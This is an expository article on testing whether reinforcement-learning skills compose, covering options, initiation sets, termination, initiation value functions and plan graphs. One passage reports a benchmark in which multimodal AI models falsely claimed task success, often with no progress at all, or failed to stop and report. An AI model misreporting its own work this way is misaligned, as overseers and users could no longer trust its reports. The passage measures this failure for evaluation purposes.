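# Testing whether discovered skills compose: sequencing, chaining and policy combination

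## What it means for skills to compose

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn a high total reward. A skill is a behaviour that the agent has learned and can run for several steps in a row, such as walking to a door. Skills compose when the agent can use them together to perform a task that none of them performs alone. Agents often learn their skills separately, and some discover them without a designer specifying any, so the skills may not work together.

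Suppose a robot has one skill for approaching a doorway and another for walking through it. Each skill nearly always works when engineers test it from its usual starting positions, but the two fail when run in sequence. The approach skill stops as soon as the robot is close to the doorway, often at a steep angle to the opening, and the crossing skill was trained only from positions that face the opening squarely. The problem is in the handoff, when one skill stops and the next starts from the state it left.

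In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained two skills: GoTo, which moves an agent to a chosen cell in a gridded room, and CrossDoor, which takes it from the cell before a doorway to the cell beyond. They stopped training each skill when it had succeeded in 95% of its last 200 episodes. On ten floor plans not used in training, hand-written plans that called the two skills in turn reached the goal 55.5% of the time. Reaching any of the four rooms requires crossing at most two doorways, and therefore at most five calls. If each call succeeded independently 95% of the time, all five would succeed about 77% of the time, so the skills' individual failure rates in training don't explain the whole shortfall. It is not clear how much of it comes from the handoffs between skills. The researchers trained CrossDoor from random orientations,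 so a bad starting angle is an unlikely cause. They trained GoTo in a single room, so the new layouts may account for much of the loss.

### Skills as options

A state is a description of the situation at one moment; for the robot it would include position and heading. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the environment returns a number, the reward. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that the agent's total, its return, is

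G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state onward. An action value is the expected return when the agent takes a given action first and then follows the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the agent's general aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

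None of this yet contains a skill, since an ordinary policy runs without a beginning or an end of its own. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied the missing parts with what they called an option, a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π is the policy that chooses actions while the option runs.
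- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

The agent may take the option in state s only if s belongs to I. It draws an action from π, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the option either stops with probability β(s′) or continues with another action from π. Their example is opening a door: the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, the option terminates when the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states in which a door is present. They also allow options whose choices depend on everything that has happened since the option began, which a time limit requires.

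Sutton and colleagues define the composition of two options, a and b, as a new option, ab, in which the agent runs a until it stops and then b until it stops. If a stops outside b's initiation set, the agent skips b. By this definition any two options compose, including pairs in which b never runs. The definition is mathematically sound, but it cannot determine whether two skills are useful to each other. Testing that requires stricter readings of both the initiation set and the termination condition.

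In the 1999 definition of an option, the initiation set contains the states where the option is allowed to start, even if it usually fails from some of them. Testing requires an initiation set containing only the states from which the skill succeeds with at least a stated probability. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) uses a set of this kind, called a success region, which contains the starting observations from which a policy reaches its sub-goal with probability at least 1 − ε. Some methods learn the boundaries of such sets from data. For instance, *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) fits classifiers to the valid start and end states of each skill.

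Termination needs similar care, because a skill can stop without succeeding. Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that a skill may stop because it reached its aim, because it ran out of time or because something went wrong. Quartey adds that for two skills to compose, the places where the first can end have to be linked to the places where the second can work. In the doorway example, both skills have good initiation sets and termination conditions, but the places where the first ends don't overlap with the places where the second can start.

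### Skills that no designer specified

A designer who writes a skill for approaching a door knows that the robot will go through it next, and can make the robot turn to face the opening. An agent that discovers its own skills doesn't prepare for the next skill in this way unless the discovery objective accounts for it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys the discovery methods in use, and most of those that learn from the agent's own reward-free exploration optimize one of four objectives.

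Subgoal methods pick out states that seem worth reaching and reward a skill for getting there. Many look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, that a large share of paths must pass through.

Coverage-based methods reward skills that take the agent to regions it would seldom reach by moving randomly. Covering options, for example, are designed to shorten the time an agent choosing at random needs to visit every state.

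The method maximises empowerment, which is the agent's control over what happens. It measures this as the mutual information between the choice of skill and the state in which the skill ends. This is roughly how much knowing the chosen skill reduces uncertainty about the end state.

DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need") trains a second network, a discriminator, to predict from the visited states which skill is running, and it rewards skills that are easy to predict. The reward for skill z in state s is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q is the discriminator's estimate and p is how often the agent picks z. With ten equally likely skills, the reward is log 10, about 2.3, when the discriminator is certain of the correct skill, and zero when it gives all ten the same probability.

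Klissarov and colleagues classify diversity methods under empowerment because both rely on mutual information, and the boundary between the two is not sharp. For composition, this classification matters less than how the methods define a skill's initiation set and termination condition. Most empowerment and diversity methods let every skill start in any state, so the initiation set excludes nothing. They also stop each skill after a fixed number of steps, whatever state it has reached, perhaps with a robot in mid-stride. Bottleneck methods have more useful termination conditions because each skill ends at a definite place, but they too usually let skills start anywhere by default.

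Skill chaining is an exception because it trains each new skill to end where the next one in the chain can succeed. The agent works backward from a goal. It first learns a skill that reaches the goal and estimates the states from which that skill succeeds. It then trains a second skill to end in one of those states, and continues this way until the chain covers the starting state. According to Klissarov and colleagues, most other methods leave sequencing until after discovery, which is why their skills need a separate test.

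### What single-skill scores leave out

Researchers usually judge discovered skills, individually or as a set, by one or more of four metrics. Each measures a real property of the skills, but skills can score high on all four and still be useless when combined.

Success rate is the simplest measure. It averages a skill's chance of success over the states from which the tester starts it, so it depends on which states the tester chooses. If p(s) is the crossing skill's chance of success from state s, its isolated success rate is the average of p(s) over its usual starting states. Its in-chain success rate is the average of p(s) over the states in which the approach skill leaves the robot, counting only runs that reach the crossing skill. The two rates can differ even though the skill is the same, because they weight the states differently.

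Suppose, for example, that the crossing skill succeeds 98% of the time when the robot faces the opening and 20% of the time from a steep angle, and that half of the successful approaches end at a steep angle. Isolated success is 98%, because the usual starts all face the opening, while in-chain success is 59%. If the approach skill succeeds 95% of the time, the pair succeeds 56% of the time. Training the approach skill further, to 99%, would raise the pair only to 58%, because most failures come from crossings that start at a steep angle. An engineer who looked only at the two isolated success rates would miss this.

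*Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition* (Li, Zhao and Yu, 2026) describes how a robot can open a drawer successfully but leave things so that it cannot then fetch an object or put one away. According to the paper, the robot's starting position affects both the first skill and the state in which the next skill begins, so a position that favours the first skill may not favour the whole task. Li, Zhao and Yu therefore use past runs to estimate three quantities separately: whether the first skill works, whether the next one succeeds after the first has worked, and whether the full sequence completes.

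Distinguishability is the accuracy with which an observer or a discriminator can tell skills apart. It suits diversity methods because it is close to what they optimise. But a skill can be easy to distinguish and still be hard to sequence. If a robot always falls on its left side, the skill is very easy to recognise, but hardly any other skill can start from there. A distinctive skill may also be erratic, ending in states that are scattered over a wide area even though no other skill visits them. The paper on DADS, a later method that also rewards predictable effects, makes a related criticism of DIAYN, that its skills can have unpredictable effects and so be hard to sequence. Klissarov and colleagues repeat this criticism.

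State coverage is the share of the environment that a set of skills visits. If the tester resets the agent to a common starting point before each skill, as is natural when scoring skills one at a time, coverage measures how much the agent can reach with single skills. It does not measure whether the agent can follow one skill with another. A skill that reaches a new part of the environment therefore adds to coverage even if no other skill can proceed from where it ends.

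Return after fine-tuning is the reward the agent earns on a chosen task after further training on it, starting from the discovered skills. It seems the closest of the four to practical use, but it is probably the hardest to interpret here. If the further training alters the skills, it may fix a bad handoff between them. It may also teach the agent to rely on one skill and ignore the rest. A high return could result from either of these changes, or from skills that fitted together well from the start.

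Ten skills have ten individual success rates but form ninety ordered pairs of different skills. Order matters because crossing a doorway and then approaching it is a different problem from approaching it and then crossing it. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* points out that a new sequence or handoff can create start states that the skills must cover. Per-skill scores don't measure how well the skills handle these states unless the tester started each skill from the states that every other skill leaves behind.

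### Composition in time and composition in policy

So far, only one skill has been in control at a time, which is composition in time. A high-level controller, which may be a fixed script, a planner, a learned policy or a language model, picks a skill, lets it run until it stops, and then picks again. Some controllers interrupt a skill before its natural end when another looks better. This can correct a poor choice, but handoffs may then happen midway through a skill, and a test that covers only normal endings would miss them.

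Composition in policy means that several skills shape each action. The agent might average its skills' recommended actions, or it might compare each skill's predicted action values for the new goal and take the action with the highest value. The second method is the idea behind generalized policy improvement, which often gets its predictions from successor features. Because no skill hands over to another, initiation sets and termination conditions are not relevant. Success depends instead on whether the predictions are accurate for a goal that no skill was trained on, and whether the mixed behaviour is coherent.

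Two skills can work in sequence but fail when their actions are averaged, or the reverse. Suppose one skill passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right. Both end in the open, facing forward, so either can follow the other down a row of pillars, but averaging their actions at any one pillar steers the robot into it. Now suppose one skill runs north and another runs east, and neither ever slows down. Averaging their actions produces a usable run to the north-east, but neither can be followed by a skill that must start from a standstill, such as picking up a cup.

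Some agents both blend skills and run the blends in sequence. In the option keyboard, which Klissarov and colleagues describe, the high-level policy picks weights that define a blended skill. Every action of the blend draws on all the base skills, and the blend runs until it stops and the policy chooses new weights. Such an agent can fail because a blend is bad, or because a good blend ends in a state where the next one cannot begin. A single score for the finished task would not distinguish these two failures.

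### The order of the tests

Testing sensibly begins by measuring the states from which each skill succeeds and the states in which it stops, with their frequencies. Without these measurements, a tester who sees a pair of skills fail cannot tell whether the second skill is weak everywhere or only in the states where the first one leaves it. The next step is to test pairs. Li and colleagues call two-stage composition the minimal setting that isolates the effect of a handoff, since a single skill contains none. Longer chains follow, because small errors that a second skill tolerates may build up by the fifth.

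When a chain of skills fails, the tester has to find the cause before fixing it, because different causes need different remedies. The approach skill may have stopped in a bad state, the crossing skill may work from too narrow a range of starting states, or the controller may have chosen the wrong skill. After a repair, the tester has to repeat the tests from the beginning, since retraining a skill to suit one neighbour can shift its end states and spoil its fit with another. Policy combination needs its own tests, on goals for which none of the skills trained. The tester compares whole skill sets last, and the comparison is fair only if each set gets the same controller, tasks and allowance of further training.

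## Measuring where a skill works and where it ends

To measure a skill, the tester chooses a set of start states, resets the simulator to one of them, runs the skill until it stops, and records the complete final state and whether the skill succeeded. With enough runs from enough states, the tester can estimate the initiation set from the starts that led to success, and the termination states and their frequencies from the recorded final states. The difficulty is mostly in the choices made before the first run, such as which start states to use, and in defining success for a skill that nobody designed.

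### Start states, threshold and number of trials

A tester can start a skill from every state in a small world but needs a sample of states in a larger one. Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2023) used both approaches in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. In FourRooms, a grid world of four connected rooms, they started each skill from every empty cell. On the first screen of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, they used 100 scattered start states, all with the player on the ground, not too close to the skull, and not yet holding the key. Without such exclusions, some failures would be due to hopeless starts rather than to the skill.

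When a few continuous variables describe the starting state, a space-filling sequence covers their range more evenly than random draws. Li and colleagues used one such sequence, the Sobol sequence, as the baseline in their search for good robot positions in front of a drawer. The positions varied by up to 25 cm along one axis, 20 cm along the other, and 30 degrees in rotation. The sample should also include the states in which other skills stop, because testing whether one skill can follow another depends on them.

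The tester then needs to set a threshold for how often the skill must succeed from a state for that state to count. Bagaria and colleagues used 0.5, which is reasonable for an agent that is still learning and has to keep practising. That is far too low for a finished skill in a long chain, since a chain of five skills that each succeed independently half the time would be completed only about 3% of the time.

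If both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, one run per state is enough. Otherwise, each run succeeds with some probability, which the tester has to estimate from repeated runs. For a state with a true success rate of 80%, the standard error of the estimate is about 9 percentage points with 20 runs and 4 with 100. Running a single skill 100 times from each of 100 states takes 10,000 runs, so testers often settle for a pass-or-fail rule that needs fewer.

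Li and colleagues accept a starting position if the robot succeeds in at least five of six fresh runs, and they stop early once the outcome is certain. By the binomial formula, a position with a true success rate of 90% passes this rule 89% of the time, and a position with a rate of 50% passes 11% of the time. With only one run, the second position would pass half the time. They don't count the successful run that first drew attention to the position, since including it would bias the estimate upward. In their tests, positions chosen only from records of other kitchens were unreliable in 7 of 12 new settings on one two-skill task and in 11 of 12 on another. The five-of-six rule rejected all of these unreliable positions, though it often left the robot with no accepted position.

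### What counts as success

A discovered skill that can start anywhere and runs for a fixed number of steps has no built-in success condition, so the tester has to supply one.

One way to measure where a skill ends is to declare a subgoal, such as "the robot is within half a metre of the door", and score how often the skill reaches it. A planner can use the result directly. But the skill was not trained to reach that subgoal, so a low score may only mean that the tester guessed its purpose wrongly. The test also covers only the variables in the subgoal. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to open a drawer and then choose a measuring cup. The second skill failed in 37.5% of the runs in which the robot had opened the drawer. The drawer was accessible in all of these runs, so checking the subgoal could not show which end states would let the second skill succeed.

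The other way is to take the skill's usual behaviour as the standard. The tester runs the skill many times from its normal starting states, finds the region where it nearly always ends, and counts a run from anywhere else as a success if it ends in the same region. Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2021), in *Direct then Diffuse*, built a similar criterion into a discovery method, UPSIDE. Each skill runs for a fixed number of steps, and the agent then moves at random for a while around the place it has reached. A discriminator uses the states visited in this random phase to predict which skill the agent ran. UPSIDE keeps a skill only if the discriminator's average probability for the correct skill reaches a set threshold, and it looks for the largest number of skills that can all pass.

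This criterion needs no designer, but it has blind spots of its own. Like other measures of distinguishability, it would pass a skill that always ends in a fall. Two skills that both reach the same useful spot every time would fail, because the discriminator could do no better than guess between them. (A tester who only wants to know whether a skill is consistent should measure how tightly its end states cluster, and ignore the other skills.)

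The criterion also does not test whether a skill works from other starting points. In UPSIDE, every episode begins from a designated initial state, and the skills form a tree in which each new skill starts where its parent ends. Kamienny and colleagues argue that a skill that reliably reaches a distinct region is reusable and suited to composition. This seems right when the skill follows its ancestors in the tree, but the threshold does not measure whether it would also work after a skill from another branch.

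A skill that produces a change, such as moving three metres forward, ends somewhere new from every new start, so a tester who looks for the usual end region will record a string of failures. The tester should instead compare the change from start to end across runs. Some discovery methods, such as Relative VIC, described by Klissarov and colleagues, already reward a skill for causing a characteristic change in the state wherever it begins.

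### Stopping and succeeding

A fixed-length skill stops after a set number of steps, whether or not it has done its job. A skill with a learned termination condition can also fail by stopping before the job is done or by continuing afterwards.

The second fault is easy to overlook because a single success score doesn't distinguish it from plain failure. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a test of 20 multimodal AI models on 1,000 simulated household episodes. The models saw only a first-person camera image at each step, had no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each episode with a report on the state of the task. One score, W, is the share of episodes in which the goal condition held at the end. The other, B, counts only those episodes that the model also ended with a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the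 same W, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%.

Most of InternVL's loss came from not stopping. Of the 399 episodes in which it met the goal, 201 ran out of steps with no report, and most of its actions after meeting the goal were navigation commands. Other models claimed success without having met the goal. In 69.9% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a report that contradicted the true state. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no measurable progress on the task.

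They also told the models when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked. InternVL then hit far fewer blocked paths but ran out of steps without a report about as often as before, which suggests that getting stuck did not fully explain its trouble with stopping. The two scores can also be used for skills learned by reinforcement, and they take almost no computation if the simulator can check the goal at every step. The percentages don't transfer to those skills, because they come from general-purpose models carrying out whole tasks.

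Checking only at the end would still miss a skill that reaches its goal and then undoes it, for instance by walking through a doorway and back. So for each run the tester should record the start state, the step at which the goal first held, whether it still held at the end, what ended the run, how long it lasted, and the full final state. Quartey describes the model a planner needs as the joint probability of a skill's final state and duration, given its start state. The recorded runs are samples from that distribution. Because the distribution depends on the start state, a list of end states without the matching start states can mislead when the skill starts somewhere new.

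The record should also include failed runs, because if the high-level controller doesn't detect that a skill has timed out, the next skill will start from whatever state the failure left the robot in. The full state includes velocities, joint angles and object positions as well as the robot's location, since a robot at the same spot can be standing still or toppling over.

### Estimating the set from data

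Trials measure a skill's success only for the starting states the tester tried. To predict success from other states, the tester can fit an estimator to the recorded runs.

The simpler estimator is a success classifier, which predicts the probability of success from the state. It learns by treating every state along a successful run as a positive example and every state along a failed run as a negative one. According to Bagaria and colleagues, this is sound when the skill's policy is fixed, so a tester who has frozen the discovered skills can rely on the classifier alone.

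Their alternative is the initiation value function. It uses the machinery that reinforcement learning normally applies to rewards, but what it predicts is success. Let c(s) equal 1 if state s satisfies the skill's subgoal and 0 otherwise, and let H be the maximum number of steps. The function is

V(s₀) = E[c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(s_H)] = P(the skill reaches its subgoal from s₀)

The run ends when the skill first reaches the subgoal, so the sum is either 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of reaching the subgoal. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), because discounting would make states look less reliable just for being further away. The estimated initiation set is every state with V(s) above the threshold.

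The agent can learn V from single steps, without waiting for the end of a run. After a step from s to s′, it computes what Klissarov and colleagues write as a temporal-difference error,

δ = c(s′) + (1 − c(s′))·V(s′) − V(s)

and moves its estimate by a fraction α of that error: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. If s′ satisfies the subgoal, the target for V(s) is 1. If not, the target is the current estimate for s′. Suppose V(s) is 0.5, V(s′) is 0.8 and α is 0.1. The error is 0.3 and the new estimate for s is 0.53. The agent has raised its estimate without yet knowing how the run will end.

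A tester needs to check an initiation set supplied with a skill before relying on it, because not every method uses the term for states from which the skill works. In *Toward Discovering Options That Achieve Faster Planning*, Wan and Sutton (2022) replace the set with an interest function, which gives the probability that a planner will consider the option in each state. Their objective rewards the agent for considering few options at each decision. In their example, an agent that is full doesn't spend time considering how to find food. A low value therefore means that the option isn't worth considering in that state, though it may still work there.

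### When the skill is still learning

Testers often receive skills whose initiation sets were learned during training, and retraining a skill to fix a handoff changes its policy again. In both cases, the initiation-set classifier has three faults, which Bagaria and colleagues describe.

Labels that record where a skill succeeds or fails become outdated as its policy learns. When a run fails early in training, every state along it is labelled negative. The policy may later learn to succeed from those states, but the old labels stay in the data. Discarding old data would waste much of it, and there is no obvious age at which a label stops being valid.

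The classifier gives no credit for the good part of a failed run. Suppose one run goes down a corridor, turns left and reaches the goal, while another goes down most of the same corridor and then turns right into a dead end. The states in the shared stretch are good places to start, but the classifier counts them as negative examples when they appear in the failed run. The temporal-difference update handles this better because it passes value from the successful run back to the junction, and from there to earlier states on both runs.

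The initiation set also tends to shrink and not recover. An agent runs a skill only from states inside this set, so once a state drops out, the policy has little chance to improve from it and the agent collects no new evidence about it.

The initiation value function deals with the stale labels because a recorded step shows which state followed an action in a given state, and that remains true when the policy changes. The agent can reuse old steps while evaluating its current policy from the next state onward, so the estimate follows the policy.

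Bagaria and colleagues also combine the two estimators. They weight each of the classifier's training examples by how well it agrees with the current value function. A positive example at state s gets weight V(s), and a negative one gets 1 − V(s). If an early failure left a negative label on a state where V has since risen to 0.9, that example now gets a weight of 0.1. They recompute the weights and refit the classifier after every run of the skill.

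Neither change stops the shrinking, so they add a bonus, B(s), and admit every state where V(s) + B(s) exceeds the threshold. This is meant to let in states where the policy may still improve. One version of the bonus is how much V(s) has recently changed, in either direction. Another is c/√N, where c is now a constant and N is the number of times the agent has run the skill from that state. With c at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, a state with V(s) = 0.3 is admitted after 4 attempts, when the total is 0.55. By 25 attempts the total has fallen to 0.4, and the state is excluded with more evidence to support that decision.

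The enlarged set is meant for practice, not for deciding whether a skill works. Klissarov and colleagues describe a related precaution in skill chaining. The agent assumes a skill will work from uncertain states when choosing where to run it, but not when choosing where another skill should end.

### Accuracy and size together

Bagaria and colleagues compared the estimators using subgoals written by hand. FourRooms had four skills, one for reaching the centre of each room. Montezuma's Revenge had five skills, which were reaching the left door, the right door, the bottom left and the bottom right of the screen, and getting the key. In every training episode, they reset the simulator to each start state in turn for each skill, recorded whether the estimator included that state in the initiation set, then ran the skill and recorded whether it succeeded. The agent could learn from a run only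 if the estimator had included the start state in the initiation set.

They report two measures. Accuracy is how often the estimator's prediction matched the outcome. Size is the fraction of start states from which the skill succeeded, whatever the estimator predicted.

If accuracy were the only measure, an empty set could score perfectly. When an estimator predicts that the skill will fail everywhere, the policy gets no data and doesn't improve. It then does fail everywhere, so every prediction is correct even though the skill can do nothing. Measuring the set's size would reveal this, because the size would be zero.

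Averaged over five training runs, the initiation value function and the weighted classifier were both more accurate than the plain classifier, and both produced skills that worked from more states. The plain classifier became less accurate during training because its estimated set of states where a skill works stayed small while the policy improved and the true set grew. The exploration bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge but slightly hurt in FourRooms, perhaps because FourRooms is small enough to explore without it.

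In these experiments the estimator decides where the policy practises, so the set's size reflects both of them. For a frozen skill, size describes the skill, relative to the chosen start states, and accuracy describes the estimator. Accuracy can still be high when the estimator accepts no states. If a frozen skill works from 5 of 100 start states, an estimator that rejects every state is 95% accurate. It is safer to report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected states separately, particularly since a wrong acceptance will break a chain, while a wrong rejection only gives the planner one fewer option.

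The next experiment tested whether better sets lead to better skills. In Robosuite, a robot simulator, an arm had to open a door, flip a lever or move a slider. Each task had 250 start states, combining 50 grasps of the object with five arm poses per grasp. The agent sampled start states in proportion to their estimated chance of success. On the door, where most grasps work, the plain classifier and even random starts did about as well as the new methods. Good grasps are much rarer on the lever and the slider, and only the weighted classifier consistently produced policies that succeeded more than half the time.

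Bagaria and colleagues also measured accuracy and size in these tasks. The methods generally ended with similar accuracy, but size differed between them and rose and fell with task success. This is probably the paper's best evidence for measuring both.

The last experiment used the estimators in deep skill chaining, an existing discovery method. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, had to cross a maze within 1,000 steps, with no reward signal to guide it before it reached the goal. The older version of the method had solved this maze with a classifier that saw only the ant's horizontal position, but the same approach failed when given the full 30-dimensional state. With either new estimator, the agent solved the maze quickly and reliably over five training runs. The value function had a slightly higher average return, and the weighted classifier varied less between runs. This comparison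 is relevant to testing discovered skills because they have no designer to pick out position as the part of the state that matters.

### Skills without a yes-or-no subgoal

The initiation value function requires a subgoal that each state either meets or doesn't. Bagaria and colleagues give the example of a skill meant to make a robot go as fast as possible, with no target speed. No 0-or-1 signal describes that task faithfully, so the function has nothing to predict.

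The limit remained in 2025, when Klissarov and colleagues listed it as an open research problem and added repeated periodic motions, such as a walking gait, to the tasks it excludes. The 2026 work has mostly stayed within it. Li and colleagues define success over a whole run, which is looser than defining it over a state, but their measure is still binary. The limit is serious for discovered skills because diversity objectives produce many skills that are ways of moving, with no target state.

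Another option is to set a threshold on the return that a skill earns. *LISPR* (Graves, Jin and Luo, 2020) does this for policies transferred from one task to another. It learns the return that a fixed policy can expect from each state of the new task, and the initiation set contains the states where this return meets a baseline. The baseline can vary by state, and could be, for example, the return that an alternative policy would earn there. This works for any reward, including one for speed, but the set only has meaning relative to the baseline, because a return isn't a probability. Bagaria and colleagues point out that earlier work that thresholded a skill's ordinary value function had trouble choosing the cut-off.

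Value estimates can also be wrong where the agent has little experience. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) derives the conditions for starting a skill from the value function learned with it, but notes that this function is probably miscalibrated in large parts of the state space that training never reached. It therefore discards regions that were improbable under the training distribution before applying a threshold to the values. But the preceding skill often ends in such states, and the tester then has little choice but to reset the simulator to them and run the next skill.

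## Testing whether one skill can follow another

A tester can predict whether a handoff will succeed by measuring where the first skill ends and where the second works, then comparing the two. It is less obvious how much of the first skill's end region must suit the second, and whether two skills that work as a pair will still work when a third runs before them. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) answered both questions while studying how a robot can use its existing skills to work out which symbols it needs for planning.

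### The image of a skill

Suppose the agent might start skill o from any state in a set X. The image of o from X is the set of all states in which o might then stop:

Im(X, o) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X}

P(s′ | s, o) is the probability that skill o stops in s′ after starting in s. The image includes every possible end state, even one that occurs only once in a thousand runs.

Now take a plan o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and a set Z₀ of possible start states. The agent is certain to be able to run o₁ if all of Z₀ lies inside o₁'s initiation set, I₁. Afterwards it could be anywhere in Z₁ = Im(Z₀, o₁), so it is certain to be able to run o₂ if all of Z₁ lies inside I₂. The whole plan is certain to run if

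Z₀ ⊆ I₁, Z₁ ⊆ I₂, …, Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ Iₙ, where Zₖ = Im(Zₖ₋₁, oₖ)

and ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". Reaching a goal needs no separate test, because Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as one more skill, which does nothing and can start only from a goal state.

These conditions are sufficient because, if they all hold, the agent can never reach a state where the next skill cannot start. They are also necessary because, if one fails, some state in the image lies outside the next initiation set, and the agent has a nonzero chance of ending up there. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) presented the first version of the theory in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*. They pointed out that a different test may give the same answers in a particular environment, such as one where every skill sets flags showing which skills can run next. But for any substitute test,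 one can construct an environment where it gives a wrong answer.

A plan that is certain to run can still fail, because a measured initiation set usually has a threshold below 100%, so the skill sometimes fails from states inside it. If each skill succeeds at least 95% of the time from every state in its set, and all its successful endings lie inside the next set, a chain of three skills succeeds at least 85.7% of the time. The inclusion tests then give a lower limit on the chain's success rate. To calculate this limit, the image should contain only the endings of successful runs, since the 95% already accounts for the failures.

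### The plan graph

Computing an image is laborious because it depends on every skill that ran before. An image may also have no compact description, for example when a skill sends each start state to its own arbitrary end state. But many skills end in the same small region wherever they start. For these, the tester can replace the image with the effect set, which contains every state where the skill can stop after starting anywhere in its initiation set. The effect set does not depend on earlier skills, so each ordered pair of skills needs only one comparison.

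Konidaris and colleagues collect the results in a plan graph. Each skill is a node, and an edge runs from skill i to skill j if the effect set of i lies inside the initiation set of j. A plan is certain to run if the start states lie inside the first skill's initiation set and an edge connects each skill to the next. Once the graph is complete, the agent can discard the sets and find plans by searching the graph.

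Overlap alone is not enough for an edge between two skills. In one of the paper's illustrations, the region where skill 4 stops overlaps the initiation set of skill 3 but also extends outside it, so the graph has no edge from 4 to 3. Skill 3 can follow only some runs of skill 4, and the agent cannot control which runs those are. If the graph included the edge, a planner could rely on a sequence that sometimes fails.

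A skill with a large initiation set tends to have many incoming edges, and a skill with a small effect set tends to have many outgoing ones. This supports the long-standing advice that skills should be "funnel-shaped", taking the agent from many start states to few end states. Even a funnel-shaped skill limits which goals the agent can guarantee. For example, if a skill may stop anywhere within half a metre of a door, no plan ending with that skill can guarantee a position within ten centimetres of it.

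Some discovery methods build a graph of this kind while they learn the skills. *Skill Discovery for Exploration and Planning using Deep Skill Graphs*, by Bagaria, Senthil and Konidaris, introduced deep skill graphs, in which the nodes are subgoals and the edges are the skills that travel between them. Given a new goal, the agent plans through the graph to a state near the goal and then learns to reach the goal from there.

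When the sets are learned from data, small errors can make a strict inclusion test fail. Konidaris and colleagues showed this in a simulated playroom, where an agent moves a hand, an eye and a marker over objects. The skill that moves the hand stops within 0.05 units of its target along each axis, and pressing a button requires the hand to be within that same distance, so the true sets match. The researchers learned the sets from 5,000 positive and negative examples. The learned initiation set for pressing the green button excluded hand positions more than about 0.046 units to one side. A hand that stops 0.048 units to that side can still press the button, but it lies outside the learned set, so the pair fails the inclusion test.

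### When pairwise tests are enough

Testing pairs is enough if the state a skill starts from doesn't affect which skills can follow it. Konidaris and colleagues give two versions of this condition. The strong subgoal condition requires a skill's image to be the same for every set of start states, while the weak one lets the image vary as long as the same skills can run next. In the playroom, a hand that approaches the red button from the left stops in a slightly different place from one that approaches from the right. This breaks the strong condition but not the weak one, because the agent can press the button from either place. The plan graph needs only the weak condition.

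Their example of a skill that meets neither condition is "walk through the door you are facing". Suppose a hall has one door to a kitchen and another to a bedroom. Skill A turns the robot to face the bedroom door, skill B walks through whichever door the robot faces, and skill C picks up a cup in the kitchen. When a tester runs A and then B, the pair works every time. B and then C also works every time, because the tester starts B from its usual test position, which happens to face the kitchen. But running A, B and C in order always fails, because A turns the robot toward the bedroom and B takes it there.

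The mistake was to test B and C from a start that A never produces. If the tester had used B's full effect set, which includes both rooms, the pair would have failed the inclusion test. Using the full set is safer, but it would also rule out a working plan in which the robot first turns to the kitchen door. The effect set always contains the image, so an edge based on the full effect set is reliable even when the subgoal condition fails, but two skills without an edge may still work in sequence from some starts.

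The tester solves the problem by splitting B into two skills, both using B's original policy. One starts facing the kitchen door and the other starts facing the bedroom door, so each ends in a single room. A has an edge only to the bedroom version, and only the kitchen version has an edge to C, so the graph correctly contains no path from A to C through B.

The agent can find such splits from recorded runs. In the Treasure Game, a two-dimensional video game with ladders, doors and a key, Konidaris and colleagues grouped each skill's runs by which variables changed and where the run ended. They then compared the groups' start states. If two groups had largely the same start states, the difference in their endings was due to chance, so they merged the groups into one version of the skill with several possible outcomes. From 4,000 runs of nine skills they obtained 39 versions. In one version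 of the leftward jump, the agent started from the same block but landed on a ledge 53% of the time and fell to the floor 47% of the time, and no split by start state would separate these outcomes.

Splitting skills into versions makes the pairwise tests more accurate but requires more of them. Nine skills have 81 ordered pairs, counting a skill followed by itself, while 39 versions have 1,521. *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) reduced the number of versions by using the similar behavior of similar objects. Its agent split three skills for handling blocks into 30 versions, then found that the three blocks were interchangeable and that it needed only 6.

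### Skills that change only some variables

A robot that drives to a cupboard changes its own position but not what it is holding. Konidaris and colleagues call such a skill an abstract subgoal option. It brings some variables to values that don't depend on where it started, and it leaves the rest as it found them. The variables it changes are its mask. To compute the image from a set X, the agent first removes from X any restriction on the variables in the mask, and then adds the restrictions in the effect set:

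Im(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Remainder(X, o)

where Remainder(X, o) is what is left of X after the first step, and ∩ keeps only the states that belong to both sets.

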